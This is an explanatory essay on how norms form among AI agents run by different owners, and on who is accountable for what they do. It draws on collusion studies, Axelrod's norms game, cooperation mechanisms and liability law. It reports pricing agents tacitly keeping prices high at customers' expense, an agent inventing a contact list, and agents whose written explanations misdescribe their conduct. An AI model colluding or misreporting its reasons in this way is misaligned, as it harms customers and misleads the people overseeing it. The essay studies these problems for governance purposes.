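# Norms and accountability among AI agents with different owners

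## What a norm is, and what accountability requires, when agents have different owners

An AI agent is a system, built on a large language model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal someone has set. Organisations have begun to give agents work like pricing, purchasing and customer service, and one organisation's agents increasingly deal with another's. These interactions can produce patterns that nobody designed. Some are harmless, but others cost uninvolved people money. Research on norms among AI agents covers how such patterns arise and why they last, while research on accountability covers who must explain them and who bears the consequences when they do harm.

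### Who stands behind an agent

The provider is the company that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work, and the principal is whoever the agent acts for. A shop that runs a pricing agent for itself is both deployer and principal. When a travel site runs a booking agent for a customer, the site is the deployer and the customer is the principal. "Agents with different owners" means agents that don't share a deployer or a principal, and often don't share a provider.

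Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), commissioned by the Australian government, sorts groups of interacting agents by who controls them. In the simplest case, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect, monitor and stop any of them. Agents can still fail in this case. In one public experiment, an agent invented a contact list, and a second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents then dropped their work to "recover" the list, although humans told them repeatedly that it had never existed. After a failure like this, a single operator can restore the system to an earlier state, swap some of the models for others, or shut the whole system down.

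When agents belong to several organisations, each organisation can control only its own. The organisations may have agreed on common rules and shared monitoring, which Gradient Institute calls federated governance. Or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority, where a deployer may not know who controls the agent theirs is dealing with. The Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, says that current risk management is not equipped for such systems.

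### Three shops and a high price

Suppose three rival hardware shops each let an AI agent set their prices. Each agent runs on a different provider's model, and each shopkeeper gives the same instruction, to earn as much as possible over the long run. The agents can see one another's posted prices but cannot exchange messages. After a while, all three charge well above the competitive price for the same drill, though no shopkeeper asked for that. No shopkeeper can read the other agents' instructions or switch those agents off. The shopkeepers also have little reason to complain, since each earns more than before at the customers' expense.

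It is not obvious why such a price should hold. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives figures for a simulated market with four sellers, where each unit costs 1.00 to supply. At the competitive price of 1.33, where no seller would gain in a single round by changing its price alone, each earns 0.08 per round. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. But if one seller drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each rival earns 0.08. Each seller therefore has a reason to undercut the others, although they all earn less if they all do so.

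The best-known evidence that software can overcome this temptation predates language-model agents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two Q-learning algorithms into a simulated market. A Q-learning algorithm learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with an entry for each price it could charge in each situation, where a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round, the algorithm moves the entry it just used towards the profit it received plus the discounted value of the situation it reached. The algorithms choose prices at random at first, then do so less and less often until they almost stop. Neither starts with any information about demand.

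Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with the formula

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is the average profit per seller, πN the profit at the competitive price and πM the profit at the monopoly price. Competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. Over the 1,000 sessions of their main experiment the average was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, which is still a long way from competition.

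They then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The rival responded by cutting its own price, both stayed low for a time, and in most cases the old prices returned after five to seven rounds. The cut lost money for the algorithm that made it in more than 95% of cases. Final prices varied across the 1,000 sessions, although all had identical settings. Both algorithms settled on the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of the sessions. In the others, one seller stayed cheaper than its rival, or prices cycled.

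Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to get there, while language models need a few dozen. Lee tested whether language models still manage it when the sellers use different models. The study used the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, with reasoning set to the minimum, and ran each mix 20 times for 200 rounds. Two Gemini agents and two Claude agents reached near-monopoly profits in 19 of the 20 runs, at an average price of 2.08. With one agent of each kind, the average price was 1.41, and only three runs came near the monopoly profit. So the story of the three shops can happen across providers, but it depends a great deal on which ones. Stronger models with their reasoning switched on might behave differently.

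Sellers can differ in more than the brand of model they use, and some of these differences lower prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents built from an open model and told some of them to maximise profit over a long horizon. Two such agents priced 22% above the competitive level. This fell to 10% when one of the pair had a short horizon instead, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger and a smaller version of the model still produced prices 21% above the competitive level. The number of agents also mattered. Three long-horizon agents priced 36% above the competitive level, while five priced only 3% above it.

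The deployer's choices can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared ways of connecting a language model to a market. Agents that saw the raw record of past prices, including rivals' prices, and set one price each round could keep prices high when competing with agents of the same kind. Agents that saw a summary of their own past profits, and only occasionally set probabilities over possible prices, moved towards competition. An auditor who examined only the model and the prompt would miss this difference, and a rule that held only the provider accountable for the price would leave out the deployer's responsibility.

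### What makes a regularity a norm

Most academic definitions of a norm assume a human mind that wants the rule kept or has beliefs about what other people believe. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, argue that such definitions would miss norms that AI agents sustain by other means. Borrowing an approach from research on animals, they start from behaviour and define a norm as a regularity in a group that the members maintain through their reactions to one another, and that could have turned out differently.

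The members of a group can maintain a norm only if they can affect one another and each has something at stake that the others can improve or damage. "Stake" is a behavioural term here. An agent has a stake in its profit if it acts differently when its profit is threatened, regardless of what happens inside it.

A practice is a norm only if the group could have settled on a different one. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, nearly everyone within a village divided the crop between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings used different terms. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why people share crops, but it does not determine the shares.

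A convention is one of several equally workable patterns, which each party follows because the others do, like driving on the left. A driver who ignores it risks a collision even if nobody punishes them. A social norm is a pattern that lasts because group members react to those who follow or break it, often with a sanction, meaning a penalty they impose on the offender. Anagnou and Salge's definition covers both, including the shared names that language models settle on in laboratory naming games, where both players lose points if their names don't match.

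They turn the definition into three tests:

1. **Regularity.** Check whether the members' behaviour becomes more alike.
2. **Social maintenance.** Remove the means by which members affect one another's stakes, and see whether the regularity disappears. If it survives, it still counts as long as the same group once enforced it, as people go on obeying a rule they have internalised.
3. **Multiple equilibria.** Run the system many times from similar starting conditions, and see whether it settles on different patterns.

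Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape pass test 1 but fail test 2, because the landscape, rather than the animals' reactions, produces the pattern.

The speed race among high-frequency traders passes the first two tests but fails the third. These firms trade by computer, and the first to react to a price change takes the profit. Between Chicago and New York, a dedicated fibre-optic cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by taking only 8.5. The race satisfies test 1 because all the firms become faster. It satisfies test 2 because each firm speeds up only because its rivals' speed costs it money, and without competitors none would pay for speed. It fails test 3 because every market that trades continuously develops the same race, towards whatever limit the technology allows. Firms that held back would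 lose to the first one that did not, and they have no way to penalise a rival for being fast. Anagnou and Salge call a pattern of this kind social scaffolding. A group might replace one norm with another under the same rules, but the speed race stops only if someone changes the rules, for instance by having exchanges collect orders and process them in batches.

Anagnou and Salge use the pricing algorithms as a contrast because those agents can sanction one another and do reach different outcomes. Newer evidence makes this conclusion less clear.

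Test 1 is the easy part, since nearly all the Q-learning sessions converged. Most of Lee's markets without a GPT agent did too, typically with all four prices equal to the cent. Two GPT agents out of four were enough to stop a market from settling in nearly every run, so those markets mostly had no regularity to explain.

The dispute is over test 2. Nobody can stop sellers in one market from affecting each other's profits, since any price cut does that. The nearest available experiment is to stop them from reacting to each other. Calvano and colleagues did so by removing the algorithms' memory of past prices, and the profit gain dropped to little more than the coarse list of permitted prices would produce by itself, so the algorithms appear to pass the test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reran the original experiment with 1,024 pairs and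 found the same price wars, but they doubt that the wars keep prices high. When they forced one algorithm to raise its price, the rival usually cut its own, much as it did after an undercut. When they matched trained algorithms with others from different runs, 80% of the coordination vanished. The earlier test had used a single one-round price cut, but they computed the best possible departure from the settled prices and found that it would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. On their account, prices stay high because the algorithms stopped experimenting before they found anything better.

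The reaction to price rises counts more against calling the pattern a cartel than against calling it a norm, because a group can react against any departure from its pattern, including a generous one. The profitable departure is the bigger problem. If leaving the pattern would be profitable despite the rival's reaction, it is hard to say that the reaction explains why the agents stay. Still, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that the simple one-round price cut loses money in 92% of pairs, so the reactions seem to be part of the explanation.

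In the first 30 rounds of Lee's markets, language-model agents (Gemini and Claude) responded to about half of all new undercuts by cutting their own prices. After that they responded to only about a fifth, and they seldom changed their prices at all. This could be the counterpart of an internalised norm, or it could be inertia. Blocking the early reactions and seeing whether the high price still formed would distinguish the two, but Lee did not run that experiment.

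The Q-learning evidence on test 3 is weaker than it first looked. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the algorithms 100 or 200 permitted prices instead of the original 15, kept the amount of training the same, and found that every pair reached practically the same outcome. Some of the variety across the original 1,000 sessions may therefore come from the coarse list of prices. The language models are a better example. Half of Lee's 20 runs with four DeepSeek agents settled near the competitive price and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2, although the runs differed only in random sampling.

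The high price is probably sometimes a norm in this sense, depending on the models and the market. This conclusion is less clear-cut than the original contrast with the speed race, but the tests show which experiments are missing.

### What it takes to hold someone to account

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever has a claim to an account, such as a court, a regulator or a board. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account, from accountability as a virtue, the looser sense in which people use the word to praise an official or an organisation. For AI agents the mechanism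 is harder to supply, since an agent can sound candid and conscientious without such an arrangement.

For the shops, the forum might be a competition authority. A shopkeeper can report the instruction they gave but probably cannot say why the agent chose its price. The agent can generate an explanation, and Lee's agents wrote down a plan and a lesson every round. In four runs, Gemini agents settled on a price of 3.00 and kept it. This was so far above the monopoly level that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit, but the agents described it in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its output, so such an account is weak evidence of why the agent chose its price.

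It is also much less clear what would count as a consequence for an agent than for its owner. A fine gives a shopkeeper a reason to reconfigure the agent or get rid of it. But Anagnou and Salge warn that language-model agents may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before. By their definition, a sanction with that result has not affected anything the agent has a stake in.

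A forum also must know which kind of responsibility it is judging. A party is causally responsible if its conduct contributed to the outcome. It is morally responsible if it deserves blame, which usually requires that it could have foreseen the harm and acted differently. It is legally responsible if a legal rule holds it answerable, and some rules do so even when it is not to blame, as when an employer must pay for an employee's mistake.

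In the example of the three shops, these kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties, or on nobody. Gemini agents opened at the highest price in Lee's mixed markets and did the most to keep prices up, but they earned the least of the three models that sustained high prices. DeepSeek agents earned the most. An authority would therefore pick a different shop depending on whether it was looking for the one that raised the price or the one that profited. Blame is also hard to assign, because each shopkeeper gave an ordinary commercial instruction and may have had no idea that it would lead to high prices. The deployer who chose to feed the agent its rivals' raw prices contributed, as did the provider whose model tends to open high, but neither necessarily intended or expected the result. Legal responsibility is no easier to place, because competition law mostly targets explicit agreements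 and these agents never made one.

Three questions follow for agents with different owners. Do their norms come from the agents' dealings with one another, or from institutions that people design for them? Who is accountable for an outcome that several agents produced together but nobody asked for? And which of the mechanisms people use to hold each other accountable can also apply to AI agents, or to the people and companies behind them?

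## Two views of where norms come from: from the agents themselves, or from designed institutions

The emergence view is that AI agents with different owners will work out norms for themselves, as long as they deal with one another often enough. The design view is that agents need institutions such as contracts, shared records and referees, and that people have to design these. People on both sides can accept that agents will settle on something like a shared date format without help. They disagree mainly about norms that require each agent to give up something it could have taken.

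### How a population settles on a convention

The emergence view is strongest for coordination games, where the parties care much more about making the same choice than about which choice it is. Suppose agents from many companies send one another orders, and an order goes wrong if one agent writes dates with the day first and the other writes them with the month first. Each agent earns 1 point if the formats match and 0 if they don't. If an agent expects a share p of its partners to write the day first, its expected score is p for writing the day first and 1 − p for writing the month first. It should therefore use whichever format it thinks is more common.

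The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that people can solve such problems without an agreement, because a precedent gives each of them a reason to expect the others to follow it. The economist Robert Sugden extended the idea to rules about property in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), H. Peyton Young worked out the mathematics for a population whose members meet at random and know only a sample of what happened recently.

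A stripped-down version shows why this is enough. Say that 60% of a large population writes the day first. In each round, every agent recalls three random choices from the round before and copies the majority. If the old share is p, the new share is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three choices were day-first, and the second is the chance that exactly two were. Starting from 60%, the share rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and then 99.8%. An exact fifty-fifty split would favor neither format, but in any finite population chance soon creates a small majority, which the same process enlarges. No agent sees the whole population or aims at a common format.

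Once everyone writes the day first, an agent that switches loses the point it would have earned for matching, so the convention lasts without punishment. It can last even if it is the worse option. If matching on month-first were worth 2 points instead of 1, an agent would still switch only if it expected more than a third of its partners to write the month first. It has no reason to expect that when everyone writes the day first.

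### Why costly norms collapse in Axelrod's norms game

When agents gain by breaking a norm, a shared expectation isn't enough to keep the norm going. The political scientist Robert Axelrod built an influential model of this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). It has 20 simulated agents, far simpler than AI agents, and each gets one chance per round to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. If nobody defects, everyone scores 0. If everybody defects, each agent gains 3 points but loses 19 from the others' defections, ending the round on −16. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

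Each time an agent has a chance to defect, the program draws a number S between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given agent would see the defection. An agent that sees a defection can punish the defector, who loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. Each agent inherits two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It defects if its boldness is higher than S, and it punishes a defection it has seen with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Both traits start at random on one of eight levels from 0 to 1. After four rounds, agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Occasional mutations keep some variety in the population.

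If every agent were fully vengeful, defecting would rarely give an agent an advantage. A defector could expect 3 − 171S points, since each of the 19 other agents might take 9 points from it. Each of those agents would lose 1 point from the defection and, on average, 2S from punishing it. Selection depends on an agent's score relative to the others, and the defector's lead is 4 − 169S. The defector therefore scores higher than the others only when S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%.

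Vengefulness doesn't last, because an agent that never punishes benefits from the same deterrence as everyone else and saves 2 points each time it ignores a defection. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good, which leaves them open to exploitation by second-order free riders, agents that cooperate but don't punish. Punishing a single offender can still improve an agent's standing, because the offender loses 9 points and the punisher only 2. But when there are many offenders, the punisher's losses add up, and no other agent shares them. Vengefulness therefore declines, and once it is low enough, a defector keeps its 3 points with little risk of punishment. Boldness then rises until everyone defects.

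Axelrod's own evidence that the norm collapses was thin, because he ran the model only five times, for 100 generations each, and the runs ended in three different states. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) re-implemented the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. They also showed mathematically that, if boldness and vengefulness can take any value between 0 and 1, the only stable state is one in which every agent is fully bold and none is vengeful.

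### How metanorms rescue the norm, and how the rescue fails

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing shirkers, the agents that see a defection and don't punish it. Each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the shirker sees the lapse with probability S, and can take 9 points from the shirker by giving up 2 of its own. If all 18 are fully vengeful, the shirker saves 2 points by letting the defection pass but loses 162S points on average. Punishing the defector is therefore the better choice whenever S is above 1/81, or about 1.2%. The norm against defection took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, which again lasted 100 generations each.

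It isn't obvious why this should work, since agents also lose 2 points for punishing a shirker and could leave that to others too. Henrich and Boyd raise this objection to higher-order punishment in general, because each new level of punishers only pushes the problem back. Axelrod avoided the regress by giving each agent a single vengefulness trait that governs both kinds of punishment, so an agent can't be strict with defectors and lenient with shirkers. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. AI agents may lack it, because their owners can give them separate instructions for each kind of punishment.

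Galan and Izquierdo also ran the metanorms model for longer. After 100 generations the norm was in place in nearly every run, as Axelrod had found, but by a million generations it had usually collapsed. The norm's success caused this collapse. In the stable state with a working norm, boldness is 4/169, so the only defections left are those with less than a 2.4% chance of being seen. About half of these have less than a 1.2% chance, and an agent that happens to see one of them does better to ignore it. Forgiving agents therefore gain a small advantage, average vengefulness drops, and ignoring defections becomes even safer.

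The stable state can break down in a second way. When boldness is so low that nobody defects, vengefulness does not affect anyone's score, so it can drift downwards by chance. By the time a bold mutant appears, there may be too few punishers left to stop it from spreading.

The result also depends on details that Axelrod chose more or less arbitrarily. In a single round, an agent can earn 3 points by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish, because others can catch it 342 times. Galan and Izquierdo thought this unrealistic. They cited Yamagishi and Takahashi's example that people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but seldom at those who failed to complain about it. When metapunishment took a tenth as many points from both the punisher and the punished agent, the norm collapsed quickly. It also collapsed faster when they cut the mutation rate to a tenth.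 With a different selection rule, which repeatedly picks two agents at random and copies the higher scorer, the population was almost certain to end up in the collapsed state.

When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, however, the norm survived in almost all runs. With a larger reward, some defections continue, so agents regularly have the chance to catch and penalise those that don't punish defectors. A norm may therefore be more stable when agents break it regularly than when they rarely do.

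The short run still matters, because it is unclear how many generations of the model correspond to a month in a real market, and a market may never reach the long run if owners keep replacing their agents. Another problem is that Axelrod's agents learn by copying strategies that would be private in an online market, as Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) point out in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*. A company may be able to tell that a rival's agent earns more than its own, but it can't normally read the instructions that produced the difference.

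### Punishment can also keep a harmful norm in place

Suppose an agent loses 5 points by following a rule, and the group takes 9 points from any agent that breaks the rule or fails to punish one that does. An agent then loses less by following the rule than by breaking it. It also loses almost nothing by punishing others, because when agents comply there is hardly anyone to punish. So no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, whether the rule benefits the group, harms it or does nothing.

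Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever that behaviour's other consequences, if those who don't punish are also punished. Discussing this result, Anagnou and Salge note that the behaviour a group enforces depends on accidents of its history, so different groups enforce different customs.

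This strengthens the emergence view by explaining how agents could enforce a costly norm without a government, a contract or any shared goal. It also weakens the view, because it gives no reason to expect that the norm will be good, even for the agents that enforce it. Customers and other outsiders are in an even worse position because they take no part in the punishing. For example, the three hardware shops could sustain a high price by penalising whichever of them undercut the others.

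### Why aligning each agent is not enough

The case for designed institutions starts from the fact that owners can't write down everything they want from their agents. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) treats it as a version of the old problem of getting one person to act for another. As *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) summarises the argument, a contract is always incomplete, and so is any objective that developers train into a model. Contracts still work among people because structures outside the parties, such as courts and social norms, fill the gaps.

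A company might tell its purchasing agent to get 500 chairs delivered by Friday at the lowest price. The agent could then reserve 500 chairs from each of three suppliers, wait to see which offers a late discount, and cancel the other two orders on Thursday night. The instruction doesn't forbid this, but a human buyer would probably hesitate, because suppliers talk to one another and a court might hold that the buyer owed them reasonable notice. The company could add a sentence about cancellations, but the instruction would still have other gaps.

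Alan Chan and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that even if the purchasing agent does exactly what its owner wants, the suppliers have no assurance, since the owner may be happy for them to bear the loss. They argue that agents therefore need shared infrastructure, outside any single agent, to mediate their dealings. Hyland-Wood and colleagues apply the same reasoning to guardrails, the technical limits on what an agent does. Whoever runs an agent controls its training and the monitors around it, and can switch those monitors off. The other parties can rely only on rules that apply at the point where one agent's action takes effect on another.

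Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* that counting on providers to make their agents considerate requires the good will of every provider and user. Competition also pushes owners toward tougher agents, because an owner whose agent gives way to others loses out while the owners of tougher agents benefit. *CoopEval* looks for arrangements under which even an entirely selfish agent would choose to cooperate.

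Defenders of the emergence view can reasonably reply that norms help fill the gaps in human contracts, and that nobody designed most of those norms. The incomplete-contracts argument shows that agents need something beyond their instructions, but it doesn't show that people must build it. Whether that is necessary depends on what the agents can achieve on their own.

### Four ways to change a prisoner's dilemma

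Two delivery companies each have an agent that can warn the other company's agent about road closures. Sending warnings costs the sender 1 point and is worth 2 points to the receiver. If each agent starts with 1 point, the outcomes are as follows, with agent A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection dominates because it is better for A in both cases. The same holds for B, so two selfish agents that meet once will both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2 by cooperating.

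Tewolde and colleagues study four kinds of mechanism that can change this. All of them leave the agents free to act as before, and none adds points from outside.

**Repetition.** Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ that the same two agents will play again. Each follows a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round. An agent that keeps cooperating can expect

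2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects now gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, because from then on both agents defect:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2, where δ is the chance of another round. If δ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting 7. If δ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 3.25. The threat to defect forever is credible because an agent facing a partner that always defects can do no better than defect too.

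Under grim trigger, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other agent's last move, is more forgiving and has the same threshold here. An agent that defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth 3/(1 − δ²), which beats steady cooperation only when δ is below one half.

Neither rule works if the agents know which round is the last. They have nothing to lose by defecting in that round. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, they also have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

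**Reputation.** Agents with different owners often meet a new partner each time. The next partner can still punish a defector if it can see the defector's record. If one unprovoked defection leads all later partners to defect, the arithmetic is the same as for grim trigger, and cooperation again requires at least a 50% chance that the agent will play another round.

If the record lists only what each agent did, an agent can lose more than it gains by punishing a defector. Suppose every partner defects against anyone with a defection on its record. An agent that defects against a known defector gets 1 point instead of 0, but its own record then shows a defection, so it gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. With δ at 0.8, it gains 1 point and can expect to lose 4. A selfish agent would therefore cooperate with the defector, and the threat of punishment would no longer sustain cooperation.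 A longer record solves this by also showing whom the agent defected against and what that partner had done before. Partners can then tell a justified defection from an unprovoked one, and can also identify agents that never punish, Axelrod's shirkers.

**Mediation.** A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its choice. It announces its plan in advance: if both agents delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one. Agent A's points are then:

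| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating always earns A more than cooperating directly. It never earns A less than defecting, and it earns more if B also delegates. The condition in the mediator's plan makes delegating safe. If the mediator cooperated for anyone who delegated, A would get 0 whenever B defected, and A would be back in the original dilemma. The plan works in a single round between strangers if both trust the mediator to carry it out.

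The agents can agree to a contract under which an agent that defects while the other cooperates pays the cooperator an amount t. The lone defector then gets 3 − t and the lone cooperator gets t. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when 2 > 3 − t. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better when t > 1. Both conditions hold when t is above 1, so cooperation then dominates, as defection did without the contract. With a payment of 1.5, for example, a lone defector gets 1.5 instead of the 2 it would have got by cooperating, and a lone cooperator gets 1.5 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting.

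It matters that the money goes to the cooperator. Suppose the community instead fines a lone defector 2 points and the cooperator receives nothing. The defector ends up with 1, so it would rather have cooperated. But a lone cooperator still gets 0 and would rather have defected for 1. Each agent now wants to do whatever the other does. The fine has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, a good one where both cooperate and a bad one where both defect. Anagnou and Salge, drawing on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, say that norms in general can do this. This is also how the emergence view extends from conventions to norms that require sacrifice. If sanctions are in place, a population can tip into cooperation just as it can tip into a date format.

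Contracts can also help where the other mechanisms fail. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which one player can either take 1 point for itself or give it up so that the other can gain 10. The second player has no way to return the favour, so the first has no reason to do it, however often they meet. If the second player commits to paying 5 in return, both get 5. This assumes that one party can transfer what the other values, which isn't always true. In the prisoner's dilemma, promises of payment that each player makes on its own don't produce cooperation, so later work has used payments in small steps or contracts that both must accept.

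### What the mechanisms leave open

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of these results for any game with a finite number of players and actions. An equilibrium of such a game is an outcome in which no player gains by changing its strategy alone. If another outcome would be better than a given equilibrium for every player, mediation and contracts can support the better payoffs with strategies that no player would want to abandon at any stage. Repetition, and reputation with the longer kind of record, can do the same if another round is likely enough. In each case, the players follow the better plan as long as everyone else does, and return to the old equilibrium if anyone departs from it.

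The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. An agent gains nothing by cooperating with a partner that always defects, by delegating when the other won't, or by accepting a contract that the other will reject. A payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant only once the contract is in force. The agents still have to coordinate on using the institution, and they may need a convention to do so.

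The theorem also doesn't account for anyone who isn't a player. The four sellers in Lee's simulated market all earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive one, so the theorem applies to the monopoly price just as it applies to sharing road warnings. A mediator or a contract could sustain a cartel. Boyd and Richerson's warning about punishment therefore also applies to designed institutions, and the design view needs an account of who designs them and whose interests count.

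### Where the predictions differ

A large population with changing partners is a better test of the two views than two agents that meet repeatedly, especially if punishing a stranger lowers the punisher's own payoff. Both views allow the repeated pair to cooperate, because repetition is a mechanism in Tewolde and colleagues' sense but nobody has to build it. On the emergence view, agents in the large population that can remember and sanction one another should develop norms even when following them lowers their own payoffs, and some should enforce those norms at a loss to themselves. On the design view, the population will agree on names and formats but will keep defecting where that brings a higher payoff, or will cooperate for a while and then slide back into defection, as Axelrod's agents did. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested mostly defected in single-round dilemmas,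 which fits both views because a norm has no time to form in one round.

The two views also differ on how much outcomes should vary between populations. If norms come from the agents' own history, populations that start out alike under the same rules should end up with different norms. If norms come from designed institutions, behaviour should follow the rules, and a binding payment above 1 should produce cooperation in nearly every population, whatever its past. Mechanisms that agents can ignore should lead to an intermediate amount of variation, because a population still has to settle on using them.

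Another test is to remove the institution and see how long cooperation lasts. It should end soon afterwards if it depended on an enforceable contract, but last longer if it had become a norm, with agents penalising defectors even though no rule requires it.

Language models complicate all of these tests because they learned from text written by people who already had norms. Anagnou and Salge call a pattern "emulated" if the reactions that once maintained it took place somewhere else. Agents that cooperate in the first round, before any of them has reacted to another, may only be repeating a human habit, which would support neither view. An experimenter can reduce the problem by using an arbitrary rule that the training data is unlikely to contain.

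Many real cases will be mixtures. Anagnou and Salge give the example of a ski hill, where the layout of the runs makes it easiest to stay in bounds and the ski patrol deals with those who leave. Elinor Ostrom describes another kind of mixture, in which communities that manage shared resources design their own institutions. But the source of a bad outcome still matters to someone who wants to change it. If the three shops' high price is a norm among their agents, a regulator that gets one shop to replace its agent may find that the other two pull the new agent to the old price. If the price comes from the way the market works, changing what sellers can see of one another's prices should lower it in every such market, whichever agents the shops use.

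## The view that a person or company must always answer

People harmed by a pattern of behavior among agents will want someone to put it right, however the pattern arose, and an agent can't do that. It owns nothing, so a court can't make it pay. Fines and prison deter people because they have savings, careers and liberty to lose, but an agent has none of these, and its owner can replace it with an identical copy the same day. Krook (2026) adds in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that the law treats an agent as software, with neither legal personhood nor the capacity for a guilty mind.

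On this view, liability should fall on the people and companies behind an agent. An agent acts only because someone built it and someone put it to work, and both usually expect to profit. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the general argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to avoid the next one. A victim can do little about a stranger's agent, but its provider can test it and its deployer can limit what it can access.

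Supporters also worry that companies will use their agents as an excuse. If "the agent did it" were an acceptable answer, companies would have a reason to give their agents more autonomy and watch them less. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026).

### Four legal routes from an agent to its owner or maker

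Suppose a guesthouse owner uses a single agent, from Company X, to manage the hot water. To save energy, the agent lets the tank cool to 45°C and opens the mixing valve fully so the showers stay warm. Legionella bacteria can grow in a tank that cool, so once a week the agent heats the tank to 70°C. One week it does this without first closing the valve, and the shower scalds a guest, who loses €90,000 in medical bills and earnings.

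Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong committed by someone acting on its behalf. If a caretaker had left the valve open, the guest would need to show that the owner employed the caretaker, that the caretaker was careless, and that this happened in the course of the job. The owner would then have to pay, however careful the owner had been. An AI agent can't meet the second requirement, because only a legal person can commit a legal wrong. A court could extend the rule by analogy or treat the agent's act as the owner's own.

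In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a passenger. The chatbot had wrongly said that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders want the law to follow the same principle generally. According to Heaton's summary in *You can't blame the AI* (2026), they hold that an AI agent is an agent of whoever deploys it.

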